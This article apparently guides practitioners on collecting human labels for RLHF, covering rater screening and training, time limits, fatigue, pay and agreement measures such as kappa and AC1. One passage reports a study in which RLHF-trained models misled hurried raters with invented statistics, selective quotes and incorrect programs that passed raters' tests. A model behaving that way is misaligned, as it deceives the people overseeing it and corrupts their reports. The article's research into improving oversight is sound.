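*HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, tested 50 candidate raters on ten pairs of replies in which one reply was easy to recognize as better. Candidates needed at least nine right, and 16 of the 50 became raters. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, compared with 38% for someone who gets 80% of easy pairs right and 91% for someone who gets 95% right. The test therefore keeps out people who click at random, but it can't show how well anyone judges a close pair. On the real comparisons, the average agreement between each rater and the others ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the type of task.

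Meta gave candidate raters for *Llama 2* (2023) four tests. The first was a timed test of grammar, reading and writing. In the second, they answered 42 questions, some on sensitive topics and some that involved ranking answers, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked replies that team members had already judged, and had to match the team on at least 27 of 31 questions. A candidate who agrees with the team on 80% of such questions in the long run would pass this test 23% of the time, and one who agrees on 90% would pass 81% of the time. In the last test, candidates wrote their own replies, which is worth testing only if raters will also write training examples.

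*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as two common standards for screening. These can conflict. In the footbridge example, five raters chose the reply with a false date. A sixth who looked up the date would disagree with all of them, so screening by agreement with other raters would remove the only person who got it right.

### Two programs at OpenAI and a lighter one at Anthropic

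OpenAI built its best-documented rater program in response to a disagreement between its raters and researchers about what makes a good summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had trained a model to write summaries, and the raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore worked much more closely with their raters.

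"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes how researchers selected and trained raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, the raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

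During live work, 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they differed. The researchers also occasionally did comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video. They dismissed the lowest performers. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented on the first rater's work, and the first could respond. Allowing a response is sensible because the second rater may be the one who misread the text.

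InstructGPT needed raters for a much wider range of prompts, some of them on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on four things:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of replies
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves
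- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge

The cutoffs were 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the researchers treated these as guides and made the final choice subjectively. They then taught the successful candidates about the project, answered questions in a chat room, and revised the instructions as they learned what confused people.

Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant when it collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hoped that varied data and the combined judgment of many people would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They assessed raters on how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, rather than on their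 labels, guessing that people who did well at this would also judge well. They checked only the roughly 20 most prolific raters, who had produced about 80% of the data.

Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking, but a few practice items with dead links might have helped. Raters also struggled with counterintuitive tasks. An early version asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies and then pick the less harmful one, and some confused the two goals.

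Recent programs are harder to study because companies publish less about them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, summarizes OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT raters but finds no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Academic studies often report a simpler arrangement. For *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, researchers collected labels through Prolific, with two raters per item and hidden attention checks, which can identify people who aren't reading but don't teach raters a rubric. They discarded two submissions that failed the checks and two that were incomplete, leaving 11 raters who agreed with each other 79.3% of the time (kappa 0.56).

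### Why the agreement figures don't measure training

| Program | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries, 2019 | raters with researchers | 38% |
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | raters with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
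| Anthropic, conversations, 2022 | raters with researchers | about 63% |

Raw agreement rates do not establish that close supervision doubled agreement at OpenAI or that light instructions lowered it at Anthropic. OpenAI's raters chose among four summaries in 2019, so guessing would have matched the researchers 25% of the time. In 2020 they chose between two, which raised that rate to 50%. After correction for chance, agreement with the researchers was about 0.17 in 2019 and 0.54 in 2020.

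That is still a large rise. An easier task is a less likely explanation, because the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it as about 60% on the four-way choices in 2019 and 73% in 2020, which are 0.47 and 0.46 after correction for chance. (The survey also gives 38% and 46% for agreement between researchers and raters in 2019, but the original paper gives these figures for agreement between raters.) Something in the new program probably helped, but it may not have been the training, because OpenAI also changed its mix of suppliers, the number of summaries on the screen and the models that wrote them.

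Selection alone could produce much of the gain in agreement. Suppose half of the candidates agree with the researchers on 65% of comparisons and the other half on 80%, for an average of 72.5%. If the collector keeps only the better half, agreement rises to 80% even if no rater improves. Stiennon and colleagues hired and dismissed people partly based on their agreement with the researchers, so selection partly explains the high agreement.

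The choice of items affects agreement about as much as the choice of raters. In the 2020 project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The 77% figure is for summaries written by one model, and the estimate for the full training data was 73%. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample, because their reward model also did worse on them than on the rest. Anthropic's raters also judged open-ended conversations on any topic, while OpenAI's judged short summaries.

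In the InstructGPT study, unscreened raters agreed with each other more than screened raters did. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues selected people for sensitivity and for agreement with the researchers, and people who are alert to different kinds of offense may disagree with each other more. The two groups may also have labeled comparisons of different difficulty. Understanding the instructions wasn't enough to ensure agreement, since all 19 raters who answered a survey said the instructions made clear what to do, yet screened raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

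Agreement can also improve without a change in the raters' training. The *BeaverTails* (2023) researchers disagreed with their raters about what makes a reply harmless, for example whether it also has to be correct. They decided their criteria were too simple and changed them, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. A company that rewrites its criteria and retrains its raters in the same month could easily credit the training for an improvement that came from the new criteria.

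Higher rater agreement doesn't always produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters with low agreement, and it didn't help. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters who labeled its training data did, presumably because training averaged out some of the raters' noise. Expensive calibration is therefore easier to justify for a test set, where each wrong label directly distorts the result, than for a large training set.

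### An experiment that assigned people to training at random

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided some of these problems by assigning raters to training at random. The raters watched a delivery van move around a grid and compared two short paths. Each move subtracted at least one point, coins added one, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The tasks did not involve text or judgments of harm.

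The researchers wanted to know whether they could get people to judge paths by a particular rule, either the score so far or the highest final score the van could still reach. Suppose one path takes three moves and collects two coins, for a score of −1, but ends eight moves from the destination. Another takes three moves and collects nothing, for a score of −3, but ends four moves away. If the last move costs nothing and there are no more coins to collect, the van can still finish with 42 points on the first path and 44 on the second, so the two rules favor different paths.

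Everyone learned how the points worked before labeling. The researchers then tried three ways of influencing people:

- They displayed the relevant quantity next to each path, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate the quantity and judge by it. People worked through examples, then practiced on several sets of six pairs, with feedback on the later sets. They also learned which reasons not to use.
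- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows whether labels fitted the intended rule better than the control group's labels did.

| Change | Rule | People in group / control | Better fit to the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Score so far | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
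| Quantity displayed | Final score | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Score so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Final score | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | Score so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | Final score | 10 / 10 | No |
| Question only | Score so far | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Question only | Final score | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

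In another test of wording, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. With ten people per group, neither new question significantly moved labels toward its intended rule, and one significantly moved them toward the other rule. Collectors should therefore test even small wording changes.

The new task used a spaceship and different point values. People who had learned to judge by the score so far applied that rule to the new task too, but those who had learned the final-score rule did no better than their control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since the final-score group had to learn a harder calculation and then a second set of rules. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), that group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the score-so-far group. They also rated their own skill at the calculation lower,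 at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

The survey fits that explanation, but 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. The researchers note that people in the control group already tended to judge by the final score, so there was less for training to change. A collector who trains raters on summaries and then moves them to harm labels should test them again in any case, because success on the first task may not carry over.

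Despite random assignment, these results don't cleanly isolate the effect of training. People who had learned a rule were also asked a question that named it, such as "Which path has the highest score so far?", while their control group was asked which path they preferred. No trained group got the neutral question, so some of the effect may come from the question. The other experiment on wording doesn't settle this, because its questions only hinted at the rules.

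Each group had only ten people, but the significance tests compared individual labels, with up to 50 from each person. This makes the results look more certain than such a small sample justifies. The researchers also replaced anyone who did badly on a comprehension test. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the score-so-far group, but only 1 of 11 from the final-score group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

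Two other findings are relevant to calibration rounds. In the final-score group, success on the last six practice pairs didn't predict how closely people followed the rule afterwards, though with ten people only a strong relationship would have shown up. Following the rule also didn't guarantee useful data. When the researchers used the labels to infer the point values, those from people trained on the score-so-far rule gave worse results than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in learning from that rule.

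### Evidence from staff appraisals and essay marking

Employers have trained people to judge others' work for much longer than AI companies have. In frame-of-reference training, managers learn what each aspect of job performance means and what good, average and poor examples look like. They then rate practice cases and hear how experts rated them, much like the practice stage described above.

*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited*, a larger update by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), put the effect at 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. Accuracy here usually means closeness to experts' ratings, so these studies support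 training when experts can supply a good answer. They don't show that training improves raters' judgment on questions where experts disagree.

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced markers of English compositions. Before training, the inexperienced markers were harsher and less consistent. Training made most markers more consistent with themselves, but some remained significantly harsher than others. If the same holds for harm labels, a trained rater might apply a consistent threshold that still differs from a colleague's. Subtracting each rater's average can correct for this difference in scores, but not in yes/no labels.

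Berlin and Swanda, whose raters worked from Cisco's very long definitions of harm, think better training would probably have stopped some of them from reacting to alarming words. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, which found that agreement depends on how intensively raters are trained and how many categories they use. But they didn't test training, so its benefit for their raters is a guess. Training also has to be repeated whenever the rubric changes. Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining everyone each time costs too much, and that a language model can simply be given the new version. Whoever collects the labels could also reduce the cost by calibrating raters only on items that the revision affects.

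### When training replaces the rater's own view

The main objection to training raters is that it may teach them to repeat their employer's opinion. In Hatgis-Kessell's experiment, people trained on the score-so-far rule followed it closely but rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average. People trained on the final-score rule gave theirs 6.3. A reward model trained on the first group's labels would learn a preference that the raters only partly shared.

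Sometimes the collector wants raters to reproduce someone else's judgment. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good in their own judgment, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Similarly, when a company applies a written policy on toxic gases, a rater who objects to the policy's exception for warnings should still apply it. For this purpose, agreement with the people who wrote the rules is a reasonable test of training.

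The same training spoils the data if the goal is to learn what people prefer. Suppose the researchers prefer short replies and correct raters who choose long ones during practice. Agreement will rise, but the labels will show a preference for short replies that the researchers taught. Screening can have the same effect without any training. OpenAI was less likely to select candidates as InstructGPT raters if they disagreed with it about sensitive speech, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

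Ouyang and colleagues had unscreened raters, who had produced none of the training data, compare the finished models. These raters, like the screened ones, strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. The model is therefore less likely to have merely learned the tastes of a hand-picked group, although both groups came from the same suppliers and neither represented the public.

A collector who wants raters' own preferences can still train them to use the scale, decide when to look things up and check whether a link works. The collector should give feedback only on questions with a checkable answer. When two replies differ only in tone or length, telling a rater that they chose the wrong one will teach them the collector's taste. If the collector needs both policy and preference labels, separate groups should supply them, because people can't easily forget a rule they have practiced.

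Even briefly telling people the purpose of their work can change their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People who were told that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it fairness. They still rejected more unfair offers in a later session, after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment to give a model the norms they want it to have.

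A rater might enjoy a rude joke but mark it down because an AI shouldn't tell it. Asking a clearer question would probably help more than hiding the purpose of the ratings, since raters have a fair claim to know what they are helping to build. OpenAI's instructions for borderline cases asked which reply the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. That question is about the rater's own wishes, whereas "Which reply should an AI give?" asks for their view of how an AI should behave. The collector should choose between these questions deliberately and use the same wording in training, practice and live work.

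## Setting time limits and workload

A rater who has learned to look up facts still needs time to do it. Suppose reading the two replies about household cleaning products takes 90 seconds. A two-minute limit leaves the rater 30 seconds to check whether two products react, while a six-minute limit leaves four and a half minutes, which is nine times as long.

Short time limits therefore harm judgments of accuracy more than judgments of style. Raters notice a reply's length, fluency and confidence as they read it, but checking its claims takes a search, a calculation or a second reading, and they may run out of time before they finish.

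A reply can be well written but inaccurate or incomplete. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, had raters score seven language models' answers to 300 questions about climate change. ChatGPT-3.5 scored best for style, clarity and correct language, but came fourth or lower for accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well it conveyed uncertainty. A rater who only had time to judge the writing would have picked ChatGPT-3.5 despite its weaker content. The researchers advised raters against extensive research, so even the accuracy scores may be too generous.

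Some evidence suggests that raters in a hurry favor longer arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Next to the story, workers saw a short argument for each of two answers, one of them wrong. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of workers who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, although correct answers did not have longer arguments than wrong ones. Everyone in the main experiment had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show that the hurry caused this preference.

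### What raters miss in three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often raters with limited time approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. A model had picked one of the answers and argued for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test inputs.

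| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% given in the abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, approvals of wrong outputs rose by about 60% in both cases, while the models' answers hardly became more correct. In the first row, raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

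RLHF seems to have improved exactly what raters could check quickly. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote, and their code was harder to follow. In the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. A rater can expose these only by finding the right part of the passage and reading the text around it.

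The study shows the danger of relying on limited checking, but it never varied the time limit, so it doesn't show the effect of time itself. Raters with half an hour might also have approved many wrong answers. A loss of effort doesn't explain the result, because raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Haste in the training labels can't be the whole explanation either, because the reward model in the first row, which has the largest rise, was trained on judgments people made without a time limit.

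### Experiments that changed the limit

Shorter limits can improve labels. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge whether a document was relevant to a search, with various time limits or none. Workers with a limit matched expert editors' judgments better than those without one, and did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep workers from getting distracted. The result may not apply to judging whether a document's claims are correct, because workers can often tell what a document is about from a quick skim, but not whether it is accurate.

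In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned thirty online workers to see photographs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. The workers learned to recognize ten dog breeds and then each labeled 250 photographs, with no limit on the time they took to answer. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. The drop at 2.5 seconds could be due to chance, since each group had only ten workers, or to boredom, since workers had to wait for the photograph to disappear. The shortest limit reduced accuracy most when the dog was small in the picture, to 68.8%, compared with 95.0% at 1 second.

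Lim and colleagues argue that a consensus rule makes up for hurried answers. They sampled three workers at a time and kept a photograph only if the workers reached a two-thirds majority. In the 0.1-second group, 99.6% of the resulting labels were correct, but only 161 of the 250 photographs were kept, compared with 212 in the 1-second group. These counts are so low that the rule seems to have required all three workers to agree. Such a rule makes the labels more accurate by leaving out hard items, which are the ones a safety filter most needs labels for.

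In the pilot for their reading experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy barely changed. They admit that 120 seconds may still be too short. Reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes, so workers could only skim under any of the three limits. They also raised the limits from one round to the next while workers gained practice, which makes it harder to separate the effect of more time from the effect of practice.

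More time seems to help when people have to weigh conflicting sources. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write an essay defending a civic decision, using documents of varying trustworthiness. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers randomly varied when each person could use a chatbot. Those who had to begin without the chatbot wrote much better essays with 30 minutes than with 10. Those who had it from the start gained little from the extra time, and they did better than those who began without it when given 10 minutes but worse when given 30.

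Weighing documents is more like checking a reply's claims than recognizing dogs is, although writing an essay isn't labeling. The result also suggests that longer time limits may help little if the form shows raters an AI's answer first, as it did in *Bias in the Loop*.

None of these experiments varied how much time raters had to judge whether an AI's reply was harmful or factually correct. Longer limits would probably help with these judgments, because checking takes time, but this evidence doesn't establish how long the limits should be.

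### Fatigue over a long project

A generous time limit does not help raters who have stopped paying attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also gave the same label more times in a row, with average runs growing from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students, and the researchers see this as a sign that those two were labeling on "autopilot".

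Longer runs don't prove inattention, because they also depend on how common each label is. If the tweets come in random order, the average run is:

average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

About 15% of the final labels were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Raters who paid full attention would therefore produce runs of identical labels averaging 1.6 tweets. In a batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets, the average would be 1.9. The observed increase is small enough that a change in the mix of tweets could account for some of it.

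The problem is worse for harm labels. If nine replies in ten are safe, even a perfect rater will produce runs of identical labels averaging 5.6 items. A collector can learn more by placing some clearly harmful gold items near the end of a session and checking whether raters still catch them.

The time between the three students' labels for a tweet was the best predictor of their agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled the tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and that the students spread their work over more and more days.

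Agreement may have fallen partly because the three people stopped sitting together and talking, rather than from tiredness alone. For 901 tweets, all three reached the tweet within a minute of each other, which would rarely happen if they were working independently. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) also found that inconsistency increases with time in older collections of relevance judgments. Although the cause is uncertain, collectors have good reason to expect labels to drift during a long project.

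### What a rater's speed reveals

Abdulmumin and colleagues found no meaningful link between speed and agreement, so fast work alone may be a poor reason to delete a rater's labels. Their student raters went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the largest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high.

People slow down when an item is hard, so slower answers aren't necessarily better. Lim and colleagues reanalyzed image labels that had been collected without a time limit and found that 2,425 of 2,543 workers spent longer, on average, on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that slower workers gave better answers on some items and worse answers on others, while on others time made no difference. Under these conditions, a single cutoff in seconds can't separate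 good labels from bad.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a very fast rater whose labels the researchers kept. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, answering six questions about each pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest must have read more than 500 words a minute, about twice the usual speed, but was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace. The researchers removed each student in turn and recalculated how often the group preferred stories from "reasoning" models. Removing the fastest changed the results by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, compared with up to 4.1 for some slower students.

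That is a good reason not to delete labels for speed alone, but it doesn't show that the fast labels were accurate. The group preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time. If one of the seven students had answered at random, removing that student would have changed the figure by only about 0.9 points, so a random clicker would have passed the same test. Showing the fast rater some pairs again would be more informative, because someone who clicks at random won't repeat their choices much more often than chance. Collectors can use speed to choose whose labels to check, then use gold or repeated items to decide whether to keep them.

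### Pay and disturbing material

A flat payment rewards workers for rushing. Each of the seven students received $100 for the whole job, so at their median speeds, the slowest earned about $14 an hour and the fastest about $56. Lim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers set a flat rate from the average time in a pilot. In one, they paid 168% more than they would have if the rate had reflected the time workers actually took, and in another, they paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage. Paying by the hour avoids these problems but gives workers a reason to exaggerate their time.

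Bonuses for accuracy don't necessarily stop workers from rushing. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer. Someone who was right 65% of the time earned an average of 41 cents per question, or $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds each. Someone who guessed would average 35 cents, about 85% as much, in a few seconds. Guessing would have been the fastest way to earn money without checks, so the researchers made about one task in ten an easy test question and barred workers who got fewer than 60% of these right. About 6% of workers lost access.

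Harm labeling can also distress raters, who may spend whole days reading threats and abuse. Some may rush to get each text off the screen, and others may quit. If the people most disturbed by the material quit first, the remaining raters will probably be more tolerant of it, and the labels will become more lenient even though the rubric hasn't changed.

Measures that protect raters from harmful content can slow their work. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested an interface that softened hate speech before people moderated it and let them reveal the original wording. People worked more slowly with this interface. Among those who saw offensive comments in paraphrase, 65% said the paraphrases helped them moderate and 25% disagreed. A collector who introduces a similar interface without extending the time limit would give raters less time to think about each item.

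*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations reduced professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%, or about two seconds on a 30-second decision. Generic explanations had no effect, and moderators often ignored them. Limiting how many disturbing items a rater sees in a shift would reduce exposure more than these time savings would. Raters should also be able to skip an item without losing pay, and the collector should record the skips, because they are likely to include some of the most severe items.

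### One careful rater or three hurried ones

Suppose a collector can pay for six minutes of work on each reply. One rater could spend all six minutes and be right 80% of the time, or three raters could spend two minutes each and be right 70% of the time. If the three err independently, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

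At 78.4%, three hurried raters are slightly worse than one careful rater at the same price. But raters who all lack the time to check facts will tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a confident falsehood misleads them on one reply in five, so that each is right only 30% of the time on those replies and 80% on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority does worse:

| Who labels the reply | How their errors are related | Final label is right |
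|---|---|---|
| One unhurried rater | only one rater | 80.0% |
| Three hurried raters | independent | 78.4% |
| Three hurried raters | partly shared, as in the example | 76.0% |
| Three hurried raters | identical | 70.0% |

Adding more hurried raters wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited number, the majority vote in the third row would be right only 80% of the time, because it would get every ordinary reply right and every misleading one wrong.

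The comparison depends heavily on the invented accuracy figures. If hurried raters were right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 84% of the time, and three would be the better choice. Three raters also show where people disagree, which one rater can't, so three quick opinions may be more useful than one careful opinion on a question of taste. For questions of fact, the collector needs to measure how much accuracy raters lose when they hurry, and whether their errors fall on the same replies.

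### How to pilot a time limit

The collector first needs perhaps 100 items whose answers experts have checked without a deadline. About half should be ordinary, and the rest should be easy to misjudge in a hurry, such as a confident falsehood, a long wrong reply beside a short correct one, or a warning about toxic gas that looks like instructions at first glance.

The collector then randomly assigns raters to different limits, such as two minutes, five minutes, fifteen minutes and no limit, with the same expected hourly pay. The longest limit should allow time to read everything and look up the main claims. Otherwise all the limits in the pilot may be too short, as Parrish and colleagues suspected theirs were. The pilot should also use the format planned for the real work, since marking errors takes far longer than ranking two texts.

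Each group needs about 300 independent judgments for a good chance of distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80%. Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, so 20 raters with 30 items each would be safer. The collector should plot accuracy against the time allowed, separately for the ordinary and the misleading items. If accuracy on the misleading items is still rising at the longest limit, that limit is too short. Lim and colleagues describe a similar 2015 method by Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein that uses such curves to find the shortest time that still gives good data.

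Raters should be able to submit early, as Lim and colleagues recommend, and to ask for more time on a difficult item. The task should never expire without pay. For long texts, the timer should also allow breaks, since pausing halfway through a ten-minute document is harder than pausing between photographs. The collector can set the pay from the pilot times, preferably using a slower rater's time, because a rate based on the median will underpay about half the group.

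A pilot in which each person rates only a few items won't reveal fatigue, so some raters should work a full session, with equally difficult gold items at the beginning and end. If accuracy falls, shorter sessions may help more than longer time limits. The collector should repeat the pilot whenever a new model supplies the replies. In Wen's study, readers had the same three-minute limit before and after RLHF, but they approved far more wrong answers after it.

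## Measuring agreement between raters

After a pilot, the collector can use the labels to measure how well the raters agree. Several standard coefficients measure agreement, and for the same labels one can be 0.29 and another 0.91.

### One hundred replies, most of them safe

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 replies as safe or harmful.

| | Ben: safe | Ben: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
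| Ana: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Ana: harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies to which both gave the same label, (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%. Chance alone would produce much of that when nearly every label is "safe", and Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for it:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement to expect from two raters who use each label as often as Ana and Ben do, but independently of each other. Ana and Ben each mark 6% of replies harmful, so the calculation goes:

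- Both say "harmful" by chance: 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036
- Both say "safe" by chance: 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836
- Pe = 0.0036 + 0.8836 = 0.8872
- kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29

Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient uses the same formula with a different Pe. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain that Gwet assumes raters are sure about some items and guess at random between the two labels on the others. When at least one rater guesses, they agree by chance half the time. The labels don't show how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "harmful" labels. Here that is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.2256, and half of it gives Pe = 0.1128. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

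The collector can also calculate agreement for each label separately. Ana and Ben used "harmful" 12 times in total. They both gave that label to the same two replies, so four of the 12 labels matched. Agreement on the harmful class is therefore 4 / 12 = 33%.

Now suppose they label a different 100 replies and agree that 46 are safe and 46 are harmful, with the same eight disagreements. Pe is 0.5 for both coefficients, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

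| Measure | Mostly safe | Half harmful | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | How often do the raters give the same label? |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 33% | 92% | When one rater says "harmful", how often does the other? |
| Agreement on "safe" | 96% | 92% | When one rater says "safe", how often does the other? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | How far did they get from the agreement of unrelated labels toward perfect agreement? |
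| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | How far did they get from the agreement of coin tosses on doubtful items toward perfect agreement? |

Kappa falls because raters would agree on 88.7% of the mostly safe replies by chance. This leaves only 11.3 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and eight disagreements remove most of them. The even set leaves 50 points, so the same eight disagreements lower kappa much less.

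### Is the fall a defect?

Statisticians have argued for decades about this problem, known as the "kappa paradox". In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet argues that Cohen's Pe is a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent, and the ratings of competent people aren't, because both are looking at the same reply. Ana and Ben presumably recognized most of the 90 safe replies as safe, and kappa's baseline doesn't account for that. The chapter cites *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) as evidence that AC1 largely overcomes kappa's limitations. Gwet co-authored that study, which covered personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients.

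Vach and Gerke object that AC1's baseline is an expected rate of disagreement. In the example it is 0.1128, which is exactly how often two raters with Ana's and Ben's labeling rates would disagree if they labeled independently. This baseline shrinks as harm gets rarer, so AC1 rises as agreement becomes easier to reach by chance. In their illustration, two raters each give the common label to 90% of items and agree on only 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

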